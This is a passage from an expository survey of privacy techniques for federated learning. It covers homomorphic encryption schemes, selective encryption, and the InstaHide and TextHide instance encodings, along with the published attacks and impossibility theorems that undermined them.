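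To decrypt, the key owner needs the least common multiple of $3-1$ and $5-1$, which is 4. Raising a ciphertext to this power removes the random part, because $r^{15}$ becomes $r^{60}$, which is 1 modulo 225 for every permitted $r$. This leaves a power of 16, and $16^k$ equals $1 + 15k$ modulo 225. The key owner computes $32^4 \equiv 76$, subtracts 1 and divides by 15 to get 5, which is four times the message modulo 15. Since $4 \cdot 4 = 16 \equiv 1$, multiplying by 4 again recovers the message, $20 \equiv 5$. This is the sum of 2 and 3, and the server never saw any of the three numbers.

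The random $r$ prevents the server from identifying a client's value by encrypting every plausible value and comparing the results with what the client sent. The number 2, for example, becomes 158 when $r = 2$ and 94 when $r = 4$. The server can also multiply a hidden number by a known one, which it needs to do to weight clients by their number of records. For example, it multiplies the hidden 2 by 3 by raising 158 to the third power, which gives 62, an encryption of 6.

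Anyone who can factor 15 can decrypt these messages, so a real $n$ must be too large to factor. A common size for $n$ is 3,072 bits, which makes each ciphertext 6,144 bits long, however small the number it encrypts. A 32-bit model weight therefore grows 192-fold. Hu and Li measured a growth of about 200-fold for Paillier in *MASKCRYPT*.

### Thousands of numbers in one ciphertext

Two newer schemes, BFV and CKKS, spread this overhead over many numbers. Their security depends on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A ciphertext consists of two polynomials with thousands of coefficients each. They look random, but combining them with the secret key cancels the random part and leaves the message plus a small random error. No one knows an efficient way to find the key when this error is present, but without it an attacker could do so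 by solving a set of linear equations.

Because the polynomials are so long, a client can pack thousands of weights into one ciphertext, each in its own slot. When the server adds two ciphertexts, it adds all matching slots at once. Hu and Li found that the increase in size from encryption levels off at about 20-fold for long lists of weights. But the server cannot pick out or move a single slot, so all clients must put each weight in the same slot.

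BFV works with whole numbers. It scales the message up so far that the error affects only the lowest digits, which decryption rounds away. The sum is exact as long as the accumulated error stays small enough, although clients must first convert their weights to whole numbers, as they do for masking. CKKS works with fractions and leaves the error in the result, like a rounding error. *Federated Learning is Better with Non-Homomorphic Encryption* (Burlachenko, Alrowithi and colleagues, 2023) shows the effect in a synthetic regression problem. The squared length of the gradient, which is zero at the exact solution, stalled at about $10^{-9}$ under CKKS and fell to about $10^{-23}$ with an ordinary cipher, though neural networks rarely need that much precision.

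The random error in these schemes does not guarantee differential privacy (DP). In BFV, decryption removes the error, and the exact sum fails the DP inequality just as the count of 42 did. In CKKS, a little of the error remains, but designers choose its size to protect the key and otherwise keep it as small as they can. To guarantee DP, they would have to compare its size with the most that one person's data can change the sum.

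Jin and colleagues state a theorem that homomorphic encryption achieves differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 0$. The theorem applies only to the ciphertexts, and only against observers who lack the key and have limited computing power. The clients decrypt the sum, so they see it without this protection.

### Who holds the decryption key

In the simplest arrangement, all clients share one secret key. A trusted authority generates the key pair, gives both keys to every client, and gives the server only what it needs to compute on ciphertexts. FedML-HE works this way by default.

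The arrangement fails if a single client colludes with the server. If West passes the key on, the server can decrypt North's message and read 12. With pairwise masks, West and the server together would have learned only that North and East have 19 patients between them. The security proof by Jin and colleagues replaces the updates with encryptions of random data, which the server cannot tell from real ones, but it assumes that an adversary corrupts either the server or some of the clients, never both. Hu and Li call it unrealistic to assume that no client colludes. The assumption may suit three hospitals with a contract, but it does not suit ten thousand phones that share a key, because the key will not stay secret for long.

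In MaskCrypt, Hu and Li have each client generate its own key pair. The clients encrypt different subsets of the weights under different clients' keys, so one leaked key should expose only the subset encrypted under it.

Another option is to split the secret key among the clients. In *HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026), the clients create a joint public key without anyone assembling the secret one. Decrypting takes any $t$ clients working together. Kanpak and colleagues prove security against an honest-but-curious coalition of the server and up to $t-1$ clients.

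They also prove that such a system needs an honest server if the clients decrypt whatever ciphertexts the server presents. A dishonest server could submit something other than the agreed result, such as a piece of the model, and the clients could not notice because all ciphertexts look alike. Willow's verifiers are meant to close this kind of gap.

Splitting the key also brings back the dropout problem. The implementation of HE-OFT sets the threshold $t$ to the total number of clients, so one absent hospital would block every decryption. Lowering $t$ would tolerate more absences but allow a smaller group of colluders to decrypt, the same trade-off as in the 2017 masking protocol.

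Kanpak and colleagues use the split key to withhold even the trained model from everyone. Each organisation adapts a public pretrained model to its own data, then uploads once its encrypted changes to the final classification layer. The server merges these changes without decrypting them. Later, a client can send an encrypted query, the server applies the encrypted layer to it, and a quorum of clients releases only the predicted label. On four text tasks and one image task, accuracy was 61 to 79 percent, compared with 20 to 48 percent for a client training alone. This was 85 to 96 percent of the accuracy the same procedure achieves when it publishes the model. However, one query took 7 to 29 minutes on a single processor core, and about 1 to 4 minutes with a graphics processor. That may be fast enough for an occasional difficult diagnosis, but it is too slow for a phone keyboard.

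### Packing several numbers under Paillier

The first large savings came from packing many values into each Paillier plaintext. A ciphertext that could hold a 3,072-bit number usually carried one small weight. *BatchCrypt* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) rounded the gradients to short whole numbers and encrypted many of them as one long number. For example, a client with the values 2 and 7 could encrypt 0207, and another with 3 and 9 could encrypt 0309. The sum is 0516, which the clients read as 5 and 16. Each value needs spare digits so that a carry cannot spill into its neighbour.

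BatchCrypt cut traffic by up to 101 times, and its rounding reduced accuracy by less than 1 percent. Since packing changes only the numbers that go into the encryption, Paillier's security proof still covers everything the client sends. *FLASHE* (Jiang, Wang and Liu, 2021) replaced the public-key scheme with a symmetric one that still allows addition. Training took at most 6 percent longer than without encryption, and traffic did not grow. However, clients in a symmetric scheme must share a secret, so the scheme remains vulnerable to collusion.

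### Encrypting only the most revealing parameters

Clients can reduce the overhead of encryption by encrypting only part of each update. Jin and colleagues observe that some parameters reveal much more about the training data than others. In their method, each client measures how much each parameter's gradient changes when the client's data changes slightly. The server adds up these sensitivity scores in encrypted form, and the clients then encrypt only the parameters with the highest totals and send the rest unencrypted.

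The overhead of encryption is almost proportional to the share of the update that is encrypted. Jin and colleagues report reductions of about 10 times for ResNet-50, an image model, and up to 40 times for the language model BERT. In their attack tests on LeNet, a small image classifier, encrypting the most sensitive 10 percent was enough to stop attackers from reconstructing training pictures, whereas a random selection had to include 42.5 percent. For BERT, encrypting the most sensitive 30 percent worked better than encrypting a random 75 percent. They generally recommend encrypting the most sensitive 30 percent plus the first and last layers. By the same proportionality, this would reduce overhead by a factor of about three, far less than the reductions reported for ResNet-50 and BERT.

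MaskCrypt, by Hu and Li, selects parameters differently. An attacker who cannot see an encrypted weight can substitute its value from an earlier round, so MaskCrypt chooses the weights whose old values would make the exposed model fit the client's data as badly as possible. All clients must encrypt the same positions because the server cannot rearrange slots. Each client ranks the positions it prefers to encrypt, and the server merges the lists by taking first choices, then second choices, until the quota is full.

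With 20 percent of the weights encrypted, MaskCrypt reduced traffic by up to 4.15 times compared with full encryption. If encryption makes a number 20 times larger, selective encryption should send $0.2 \cdot 20 + 0.8 = 4.8$ units for every 20 under full encryption, a similar reduction of 4.17 times. The accuracy of an attack that tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data fell to 49.2 percent, no better than random guessing.

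These results show that particular attacks failed. The encryption proof covers only the encrypted parameters, not the readable ones. *Advancing Practical Homomorphic Encryption for Federated Learning* (Huang, Samaraweera and colleagues, 2025) describes the research on selective encryption, including both of these systems, as almost entirely empirical.

Gu and colleagues, three of whom had worked on FedML-HE, tested several selection rules against three published attacks. They counted images as protected if the reconstruction differed from the original by at least 0.3 on a standard measure called LPIPS, and text as protected if at most 20 percent of the words matched. The table gives the smallest share of parameters that clients had to encrypt under three of the rules. "Fails" means no share in the tested range was enough.

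| Attack and model | Highest sensitivity | Largest gradients | Largest weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverting Gradients, LeNet | 30% | 20% | fails |
| Inverting Gradients, larger image network | 30% | 20% | fails |
| LAMP, BERT | fails | 40% | fails |
| LAMP, GPT-2, first dataset | fails | 10% | fails |
| LAMP, GPT-2, second dataset | 60% | 10% | fails |
| DAGER, GPT-2, first dataset | 0.5% | 1% | 0.2% |
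| DAGER, GPT-2, second dataset | 0.2% | 1% | 0.2% |

No rule was best against every attack. Choosing the largest weights worked best against DAGER but failed against every other attack. FedML-HE's sensitivity rule failed in two of the three LAMP tests, and even an approximate sensitivity calculation took almost an hour for BERT, whereas a client gets the size of its gradients without extra computation. Choosing the largest gradients was the most reliable rule, but the share of parameters it needed to encrypt ranged from 1 to 40 percent. Choosing layers by intuition about the model didn't help much either. When Gu and colleagues encrypted all of GPT-2's attention layers, which hold 23 percent of its parameters, LAMP still recovered most of the words.

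The samples were small, with 10 images and 5 to 10 sentences per dataset, and each gradient came from a single record, which makes attacks easier. In the original tests, Jin and colleagues found 10 percent sufficient against an older attack, while Gu and colleagues, using the same small classifier and sensitivity rule, needed 30 percent against a newer one. The two groups measured similarity differently, so the threefold increase is not exact. It still matters because a client cannot know which attack someone will try on its stored updates in five years.

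Researchers disagree on what counts as a leak. Xue, Kumar and colleagues (2025) fault FedML-HE in *DictPFL* because an attacker recovered images with up to 23 percent similarity when 30 percent of the gradients were readable. They define similarity as one minus LPIPS, so the LPIPS difference was at least 0.77, and Gu and colleagues would have counted those images as well protected.

### Theorems for the readable part

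Two papers do offer theorems about selective encryption, but both add noise to the parameters that stay readable. Jin and colleagues assume Laplace noise, which resembles the Gaussian kind but has heavier tails. If $\Delta f_i$ is the most that one person can change parameter $i$ and $b$ is the scale of the noise, the total privacy budget is

$$\varepsilon = \sum_{i \text{ readable}} \frac{\Delta f_i}{b}$$

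$J$ is this total when every parameter is readable. Jin and colleagues assume that the sensitivities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and show that encrypting the most sensitive share $p$ reduces the budget to $(1-p)^2 J$. For $p = 10$ percent, this is $0.81J$, a modest improvement. With LeNet's 88,648 parameters and $b = 1$, $J$ is about 44,000, and encrypting 10 percent reduces the budget to about 36,000. Tighter accounting would give a smaller number, but the theorem as stated guarantees practically nothing at this noise level. Adding noise is also optional in their algorithm, and the theorem does not apply to clients who skip it.

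Huang and colleagues bound the error of any attempt to reconstruct a record. Let $m$ be the number of values in a record, $D$ the number of model parameters, $z$ the encrypted share, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of Gaussian noise on the readable gradients. Their theorem states that the average squared error $E$ satisfies

$$E \;\ge\; \frac{m}{\dfrac{D(1-z)}{\sigma^2}\, G + \lambda}$$

Here $G$ measures how strongly the readable gradients react to the data, and $\lambda$ measures how much an attacker already knows about such data. The bound rises when clients encrypt more parameters or choose the most reactive ones, which supports the idea behind selective encryption. But it falls to zero as $\sigma$ does, so without noise the theorem does not rule out perfect reconstruction unless every parameter is encrypted.

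Adding a little noise may not make the bound useful. Huang and colleagues trained three image models with noise on every gradient entry. Training was nearly unaffected at $\sigma = 10^{-6}$, got worse at $10^{-3}$, and failed at 1 or more. At $\sigma = 10^{-6}$, $1/\sigma^2$ is a trillion, so the guaranteed error is close to zero unless $G$ is extremely small. Clients who want a useful guarantee for the readable part therefore have to add the kind of noise that encryption was supposed to make unnecessary.

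### Sending less and encrypting all of it

DictPFL, which Xue and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, avoids the problem by encrypting everything it sends. It reduces the number of parameters that clients train and share.

The clients start from a pretrained model. For each matrix of weights $W_0$, they keep the original fixed and learn only a correction:

$$W = W_0 + D \cdot T$$

The "dictionary" $D$ is a tall, narrow matrix that all clients derive from the pretrained weights and never change. They train only the "lookup table" $T$, which determines how to mix the columns of $D$. If $W_0$ has 768 rows and 768 columns and $D$ has 4 columns, $T$ contains 3,072 numbers, compared with 589,824 in $W_0$. Clients encrypt $T$'s updates before sending them and send no other updates.

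Clients then skip the entries of $T$ that have stopped changing. They must all skip the same entries so that their encrypted slots match, whereas in ordinary federated learning each client could drop its own smallest values and tell the server which ones. The clients therefore base the choice on the combined gradients of past rounds, which all of them have already seen. By default, they drop an entry after it has been among the smallest 70 percent for three rounds in a row. They use a shared random seed to occasionally restore dropped entries, along with the changes accumulated since, in case those entries matter again.

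Compared with encrypting the full model, DictPFL reduced traffic by 402 to 748 times and made training 28 to 65 times faster. Compared with FedML-HE at 10 percent encryption, it sent 51 to 155 times less data and ran 4 to 19 times faster. Training with DictPFL took less than twice as long as training without encryption. On a set of retinal scans, the fully encrypted model was 82.74 percent accurate, while DictPFL reached 81.99 percent with a dictionary of 4 columns but only 74.26 percent with 2.

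Much of this saving comes from training a smaller set of parameters, which would shrink masked updates just as well. The baseline may also have been unusually slow, because Xue and colleagues set up CKKS for 12 successive multiplications. Averaging needs at most one, and the unused capacity makes every ciphertext larger. The main comparisons used pretrained transformer models and three clients with similar data. Xue and colleagues leave phones and other kinds of model to future work.

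The security argument is simple because the CKKS proof covers every update the server receives. The argument assumes an honest-but-curious server and a trusted authority that issues the keys. The clients share one secret key, as in FedML-HE, so a single client can expose the others' updates by colluding with the server.

### Moving the work to the server

Phones and sensors may struggle to encrypt with BFV, but hybrid encryption shifts the work to the server. In the system that Correia, Silva and colleagues (2025) describe in *Federated Learning*, each client encrypts its update with PASTA, a fast symmetric cipher whose output is hardly larger than its input. The client also sends the PASTA key, encrypted under BFV. The server then runs PASTA's decryption procedure on the encrypted key, without seeing the key. The result is the update encrypted under BFV, which the server can add to the others.

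With 12 clients and a model of about 8,000 parameters that recognises handwritten digits, uploads were more than 2,000 times smaller than with BFV alone, and each client's running time fell by 30 percent. Accuracy was 97.6 percent, against 98.9 percent without encryption. The upload saving depends heavily on the BFV baseline, which seems to have packed its ciphertexts poorly, since well-packed BFV makes data about 20 times larger, according to Hu and Li. Downloads did not shrink, so total traffic only halved.

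This required about 15,600 times more server computation per client. Converting one client's 8,000 parameters took 1,451 seconds. The time grows in proportion to the model's size, so ten million parameters would take three weeks per client in each round. Parallel processing could shorten the wait, but someone would still have to pay for the computing. The arithmetic also wraps around at 65,537, which limited the test to four training clients per round.

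Correia and colleagues argue that their design is secure because the two ciphers it uses are secure. They assume that a trusted authority distributes the keys and that all clients are honest and do not collude with the server. They acknowledge that a malicious client could use the shared BFV key to recover another client's PASTA key and then decrypt that client's update.

### Ordinary ciphers and no addition

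Burlachenko and colleagues use AES, the standard cipher that protects most internet traffic. AES does not allow addition on encrypted numbers, so they arranged the training so that the server has nothing to add. In each round, a shared random seed divides the positions in the gradient among the clients, and each client sends only the entries at its own positions. The server joins the encrypted pieces end to end and sends them to all the clients.

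Suppose three clients have the gradients (3, 6, 0), (0, 3, 6) and (3, 0, 9). Their average is (2, 3, 5). If the first client sends its first entry, the second its second and the third its third, the joined result is (3, 3, 9). This differs from the average, so the method does not preserve the exact sum as the other schemes do, but the differences cancel out over many random assignments. The error disappears in the special case where one model fits every client's data perfectly.

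With ten clients and an image model of 11 million parameters, each client's message shrank from 42.65 megabytes under ordinary, unencrypted federated averaging to 4.26 megabytes, because each client sent only a tenth of the gradient. AES added 32 bytes per message. CKKS at a comparable level of security needed more memory than the test machine had.

Unlike homomorphic encryption, AES in the mode they used is also proven to detect tampering. Under Paillier, the server could multiply the ciphertext 32 by an encryption of 1, and the clients would decrypt 6 without noticing. Any scheme that lets a server compute on ciphertexts also lets it alter them. With AES, a changed ciphertext fails a check, and the clients stop training.

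That proof covers attacks by outsiders and the server, as long as they do not have the key. Clients have no protection from one another because they all share the AES key. Since nobody adds the gradients together, each client can read the others' pieces individually. A hospital would see a different random tenth of every partner's gradient in each round. Burlachenko and colleagues assume that clients trust each other and say that they provide no rigorous theory for the system as a whole. Their example of a suitable user is one person who trains a model across several personal devices.

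## The case for light scrambling of the training data, and how it fared

Masking and encryption protect an update after the client has computed it. A client could instead scramble its records before training, so that even an update sent without either protection could be traced back only to scrambled records. In this approach, called instance encoding, the client transforms each training example and trains on the results as usual, and nobody ever unscrambles them. The best-known version is *InstaHide* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2020).

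Huang and colleagues argued that the two established remedies sacrificed too much speed or accuracy. Cryptography slows training by orders of magnitude and needs special arrangements, such as public keys for every participant. Differential privacy (DP) had cut accuracy by more than 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. It also protects the finished model but not the updates that clients send during training. Huang and colleagues wanted a lightweight "encryption" that hospitals could add to existing training software without changing anything else.

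These complaints are only partly fair. Training entirely under encryption is very slow, but the same complaint is unfair to secure aggregation, which added far less overhead even in its 2017 version. The complaint about DP holds when the server receives exact updates and adds the noise itself. If clients add enough noise before sending their updates, the guarantee covers the updates too.

### Mixing images and flipping signs

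InstaHide builds on Mixup, a training technique from 2018 that blends several images into one and blends their labels in the same proportions. Models trained on such blends often become more accurate. InstaHide blends $k$ images and then flips the sign of each pixel value at random. In the version that Huang and colleagues considered safer, two of the images, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are private and the others, $p_3$ to $p_k$, come from a large public collection:

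$$\tilde{x} = \sigma \circ \Big(\lambda_1 x_1 + \lambda_2 x_2 + \sum_{i=3}^{k} \lambda_i\, p_i\Big)$$

The weights $\lambda_i$ are random and add up to 1. The mask $\sigma$ contains a random $+1$ or $-1$ for every pixel value, and $\circ$ means elementwise multiplication.

In a small example, each image has three pixels with values between −1 and 1, and $k$ is 4. The private images are (0.8, −0.4, 0.2) and (−0.2, 0.6, 0.4), with weights 0.5 and 0.2. The public images are (0.4, −0.8, −0.6) and (−0.6, 0.2, 0.8), with weights 0.2 and 0.1. The blend is (0.38, −0.22, 0.14). If the mask is (−1, −1, +1), the client trains on (−0.38, 0.22, 0.14). If the first private image shows a dog and the second a cat, the label becomes 0.5 dog and 0.2 cat.

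For each pass through the data, the client encodes every image again, drawing new images to blend it with and new weights and signs. Huang and colleagues call these random choices a one-time key. They recommend blending four to six images and giving none a weight above 0.65.

The sign flips imitate a sound cryptographic method. Flipping each bit of a message at random hides the message perfectly from anyone who doesn't know which bits changed. But a pixel value has a size as well as a sign, and flipping the sign doesn't change the size. In the example, anyone can still read off 0.38, 0.22 and 0.14. Huang and colleagues note in a footnote that flipping signs at random amounts to keeping only the absolute values.

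Neural networks learned surprisingly well from these encodings. The table shows the percentage of test images that the models classified correctly. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet is a large set of web photographs. Huang and colleagues also encoded each test image, usually ten times, and averaged the model's predictions.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
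|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 99.5 | 94.8 | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| InstaHide, 4 private images | 98.2 | 91.4 | 73.2 | 72.6 |
| InstaHide, 2 private and 2 public | 98.1 | 90.3 | 72.8 | not tested |
| InstaHide, 2 private and 4 public | 97.4 | 89.6 | 72.1 | not tested |
| DP training | 98.1 | 72.0 | no figure | no figure |

Encoding added less than 5 percent to the training time. InstaHide has a large advantage over DP on CIFAR-10, but the two methods offer different kinds of protection, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. The DP figure, which they took from earlier work, is backed by a theorem about what the model can reveal, while the InstaHide figures are not.

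### Doing the same to sentences

Words cannot be averaged the way pixels can, so *TextHide* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2020) scrambles the data at a later stage. The client runs each sentence through the language model BERT, which turns it into a list of 768 numbers. The client then blends that list with the lists from other sentences, flips the signs of some numbers at random, and trains a classifier on the result. The server still receives an ordinary update for both the classifier and BERT.

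The sign patterns come from a fixed pool because the classifier has to learn to handle every pattern in use. The pool held 256 patterns for most tasks, and larger pools made learning harder.

One test task, SST-2, asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. Huang, Song and colleagues (2020) presented both systems in *How to allow deep learning on your data without revealing your data* and reported that accuracy fell from 93.6 to 92.2 percent, or to 91.1 percent when half of the blended sentences were public. The TextHide paper gives slightly different figures for BERT, with 92.4 percent without protection, 91.7 with TextHide and 91.3 with public sentences. The average loss over eight language tasks was 1.9 points, and using public sentences added another 2.5.

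Accuracy fell more on small datasets. On RTE, which has only 2,500 training examples, it dropped from 72.0 to 65.2 percent, and to 54.4 percent with public sentences. The task has two possible answers, so 54.4 percent is little better than chance. Huang and colleagues note that training on RTE was unstable even without TextHide.

They also tested TextHide against attacks. One attack tried to reconstruct the input from the gradient, in a small image network that stood in for the text model. It succeeded in 82 percent of attempts without protection and in none of 50 once the client blended at least two examples. Another attack took an encoded sentence and searched for the original with the most similar numbers. It found the right sentence 99 percent of the time without protection, 11 percent after blending alone, and never after the sign flips. That last result is weaker than it looks because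 the similarity measure depends on signs, so random flips would defeat it even if the absolute values gave the sentence away.

### What the hardness argument left open

Huang and colleagues argued for InstaHide's security in two steps. First, an attacker with every encoding and every version of the model could compute all the updates, so the updates cannot reveal more than the encodings do. This step is sound, and it means that security depends on whether the encodings hide the images.

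For the second step, they pointed to a known hard problem. Someone publishes $N$ vectors, secretly picks $k$ of them and announces their sum, and the attacker has to find out which ones were picked. In the worst case this takes at least $N^{k/2}$ steps if the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture about the difficulty of logic puzzles, is true. Each InstaHide blend contains $k-2$ public images, and Huang and colleagues estimated that an attacker would have to try about $N^{k-2}$ combinations. With ten million public images, that is $10^{14}$ attempts for $k = 4$ and $10^{28}$ for $k = 6$.

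But "in the worst case" means only that some collections of vectors make the problem this hard. Photographs are not such vectors, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and two photographs rarely match by chance. In Mixup, which has no sign flips, finding the public images seems to require $N^{k-1}$ attempts, yet they found that about $Nk$ steps are enough for typical images. With ten million images and $k = 4$, that is 40 million steps instead of $10^{21}$. Security therefore depended on the sign flips, and no theorem showed that these restore the difficulty for real photographs.

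The worst-case result also concerns a single encoding, whereas InstaHide encodes every image anew in each pass. Huang and colleagues conjectured that nobody could tell which encodings came from the same image. Their evidence was a statistical test and histograms of a few hundred encodings, which looked alike for ten different images. They also tried several attacks without much success, and published a challenge inviting others to attack 5,000 encodings of 100 secret images, each encoding made with $k = 6$.

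### What came out of the challenge

Nicholas Carlini, then at Google, and eight co-authors solved it within weeks. They recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 images from only the encodings and the blended labels (Carlini, Deng and colleagues, 2020, *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*). They did this without identifying the public images in the blends, so they avoided the enormous search behind the estimate of $10^{28}$.

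The conjecture about matching encodings failed. Carlini and colleagues trained a neural network to tell whether two encodings shared a private image, and it was right 91 percent of the time. Another network, which compared four encodings of one image with a fifth, was right 96 percent of the time. Since each private image occurs in about 100 of the 5,000 encodings, an attacker who can group those encodings has a great deal of information about the image. The sign flips didn't prevent the attack because it needed only the absolute values.

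The recovery took under an hour once the networks were trained. Carlini later put the total time at about 12 hours on a rented graphics processor, and the cost at less than $20. The same networks worked on encodings of images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

A programming mistake in the challenge software let Carlini and colleagues check the result. The software drew its random numbers from a generator that is not meant for security, and they reconstructed the supposedly secret choices in 120 processor-hours. This gave them sharper versions of the 100 images to compare with the first set. The mistake is easy to fix, and the main attack does not depend on it.

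Carlini and colleagues found that recovery improved as $k$ grew, although Huang and colleagues had expected larger blends to be safer. Recovery improved because many public images average out to a fairly uniform background, which is easier to discount than a few distinct pictures. Carlini and colleagues consider InstaHide broken even for $k$ above 100.

Publishing only one encoding of each image does not clearly solve the problem either. In another experiment, the attacker had one encoding per private image, with three public images in each blend, and knew the 9,900 pictures from which the public ones came. The attacker identified all three public images in 69 of 100 cases and could then extract a nearly perfect copy of the private image. Huang and colleagues recommend using a much larger public collection and cropping its images at random. In their own test with crops from 10,000 ImageNet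 pictures, an attacker's 100 best guesses included any of the right images only about 5 percent of the time. InstaHide has therefore resisted attack best with a single encoding and a huge, cropped public collection, though nobody has proved it safe in that setting.

### Images without any structure

*On InstaHide, Phase Retrieval, and Sparse Matrix Factorization* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) studied "images" whose pixels are independent draws from a bell curve. These have none of the regularity of photographs, which one might suspect was the only reason InstaHide failed. Zhao Song, a co-author, had also helped design InstaHide.

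With such data, a single encoding can hide the private images completely. Suppose it contains the absolute values of an equal blend of two private images. Swapping any pixel of one image with the corresponding pixel of the other leaves the encoding unchanged. If each image has $d$ pixel values, $2^d$ pairs of images therefore explain the encoding equally well.

Chen and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can still recover a few private images from many encodings, exactly except for their signs, with 90 percent probability. When each encoding contains two of $n$ private images, a number of encodings proportional to $n^{4/3}$ is enough. For 50,000 images, $n^{4/3}$ is about 1.8 million, compared with 1.25 billion possible pairs. InstaHide would produce 2.5 million encodings in 50 passes through the data. The theorem omits the constant factor, so these figures show only the rough scale.

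Despite this result, the number of encodings an attacker needs might still grow as $n^{ck}$ for some constant $c$, where $k$ now counts only the private images in each blend. If so, blending six or eight private images, which Chen and colleagues think possible without much loss of accuracy, could provide real security. Their theorem doesn't rule this out, and neither does the attack on the challenge, which Carlini and colleagues demonstrated with two private images per blend. But no one has proved such a lower bound, so a designer who relies on it would again be relying on a conjecture.

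### The attack on TextHide

Xie and Hong (2021) broke TextHide about a year after its release. In *Reconstruction Attack on Instance Encoding for Language Understanding*, they encoded 100 sentences into 5,000 blends and tried to recover the original lists of numbers. With blends of two, four or six sentences, they recovered 88 to 95 percent of the lists on both SST-2 and CoLA, a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Larger blends gave no consistent protection. A larger pool of sign patterns, up to 4,096, slowed the attack but did not prevent it.

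But Xie and Hong assumed a very strong attacker. It sees the encodings, which never leave the client in TextHide, and knows the language model and the public sentences. It can also obtain the private dataset, although it doesn't know which sentences the client used. Xie and Hong defend this as a worst case and suggest that an attacker might generate likely sentences with a language model. They recovered lists of numbers, not words, and cite other research for turning the numbers back into text. Their result refutes the TextHide paper's claim that the encoded representations are secure by themselves, but it doesn't show what a server could learn from the updates alone.

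### What no useful encoding can hide

A better encoding might resist all these attacks, so Carlini and colleagues also asked what any encoding could achieve. They considered two aims an attacker might have. The more ambitious is to recover a training example, as they did with the challenge. The other is to distinguish between two possible inputs. The attacker names both, sees the encoding of one, and guesses which it was. An encoding that prevents distinguishing also prevents recovery, so it gives stronger privacy, and cryptographers use this standard for encryption. The theorems show that useful encodings cannot meet it.

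The first theorem covers any way of encoding a whole dataset. It assumes that the encoder learns the right answers only from the labelled data, and that the same method works for more than one labelling rule. Suppose a model trained on the encodings of $n$ examples is right at least 51 percent of the time, except with a small probability $\delta$ that training fails. Then an attacker can find two datasets that differ in a single example, with the same label in both, and tell their encodings apart with an advantage over blind guessing of at least

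$$\frac{0.99 - 2\delta}{3n}$$

To illustrate the idea of the proof, suppose a dataset of animal pictures is labeled by one of two opposite rules, "yes if the animal is large" or "yes if it is small". An attacker can easily tell which rule the dataset followed, even from its encoding, by training a model on the encoding and checking whether the model labels large animals "yes".

This is not yet a breach, because the labels differ. So the proof moves from one dataset to the other in three stages, using another rule, "yes if it is striped". The first intermediate dataset contains large striped animals labelled yes and small plain ones labelled no, which fits both "large" and "striped". The second contains small striped animals labelled yes and large plain ones labelled no, which fits both "striped" and "small". Within each stage, all labels follow one rule, and the proof replaces one example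 at a time, for a total of $3n$ replacements. Since the attacker can tell the first dataset from the last almost every time, at least one replacement must contribute at least $1/(3n)$ of the difference.

The advantage is tiny, about 7 in a million for 50,000 examples. Cryptographers would still reject it, because it is not negligible in the sense their proofs require. By comparison, DP with a privacy budget of $\varepsilon = 1$ allows an advantage of up to 23 percentage points. The theorem also applies to DP methods, and even to an "encoding" that consists only of the finished model. It shows that anything that teaches a model about the data must reveal a little about the data, but it does not distinguish good encodings from bad ones.

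The second theorem is more damaging to methods like InstaHide, which encode examples and labels separately. It assumes that a model can predict an example's label from its encoding with an error rate of $\epsilon$, and that this works for many unrelated questions about the same data. The attacker trains one model per question and applies them all to an encoding. Their answers, such as "large", "not striped" and "outdoors", form a fingerprint of the original, which the attacker compares with the true answers for a candidate image.

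Suppose a random image almost always disagrees with any given fingerprint on at least a share $\gamma$ of the questions. Then the test is more likely to return "no match" for a wrong candidate than for the right one, and the two probabilities differ by at least $0.99 - \epsilon/\gamma$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate. For independent yes-or-no questions, $\gamma$ can be close to one half. With $\gamma = 0.4$ and an error rate of 25 percent, roughly what Carlini and colleagues expect when each encoding contains two private images, the gap is at least 0.365. The gap no longer shrinks as the dataset grows.

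A designer could try to get around these limits by building an encoding for only one question. At the extreme, the encoder replaces each image with its correct label. This makes images with the same label impossible to tell apart and preserves the answer perfectly, but the encoder must already know the answers. A third theorem shows that if an encoding makes images with the same label hard to distinguish and still allows reasonable accuracy, one can efficiently extract an almost perfect classifier from it. This approach therefore can't work for problems on which nobody can build such a classifier.

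Carlini and colleagues also describe a simpler obstacle, which others proved in 2011. If clients send their encodings once and then leave, a dishonest server can train as many models as it likes. It could combine North's encoding with invented data for East and West to find out what a model would learn from North's records alone. This violates input privacy, because the parties agreed on only one result. Willow also takes one message per client, but its decryption committee prevents this attack.

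None of these theorems rules out an encoding that resists recovery. Carlini and colleagues say this explicitly and note that one would first have to define how close a copy must be to count as recovered. Xie and Hong suggest adding DP noise to the blends. PAC Privacy, a later framework, directly bounds an attacker's chance of recovery, but it also normally relies on noise.

### The Bell Labs Prize

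In December 2020, a month after the attack became public, InstaHide won second place in the Bell Labs Prize. Carlini (2020), in *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place*, called the award "a grave error". Carlini praised the first author's experiments, code and writing, but criticized the idea and the way the paper argued for it.

The main complaint is that InstaHide's privacy claim was too vague to refute, because the paper never defined what an attacker should be unable to do. Critics had to propose definitions themselves and show that InstaHide failed them. There was no clear test until the challenge appeared four months after the paper. Carlini also called the worst-case theorem irrelevant, because it shows that some dataset is hard to recover, whereas a privacy guarantee has to hold for every dataset. The sign flips seemed to make images look private without hiding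 their content, since a picture of a cat with random signs looks like noise but its absolute values still show the cat.

Huang and colleagues replied in a revised version of the InstaHide paper and in later slides, conceding that the attack produced "high-fidelity recoveries" of the challenge images but disputing how well it would work in real use. The challenge published the encodings, whereas a server in federated learning receives only updates computed from them. An attacker would first have to reconstruct the encodings from the updates, which Carlini and colleagues did not attempt. The attack's running time also grows with the cube of the number of private images. Huang and colleagues estimate that attacking the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 would take more than 2,000 hours on a graphics processor.

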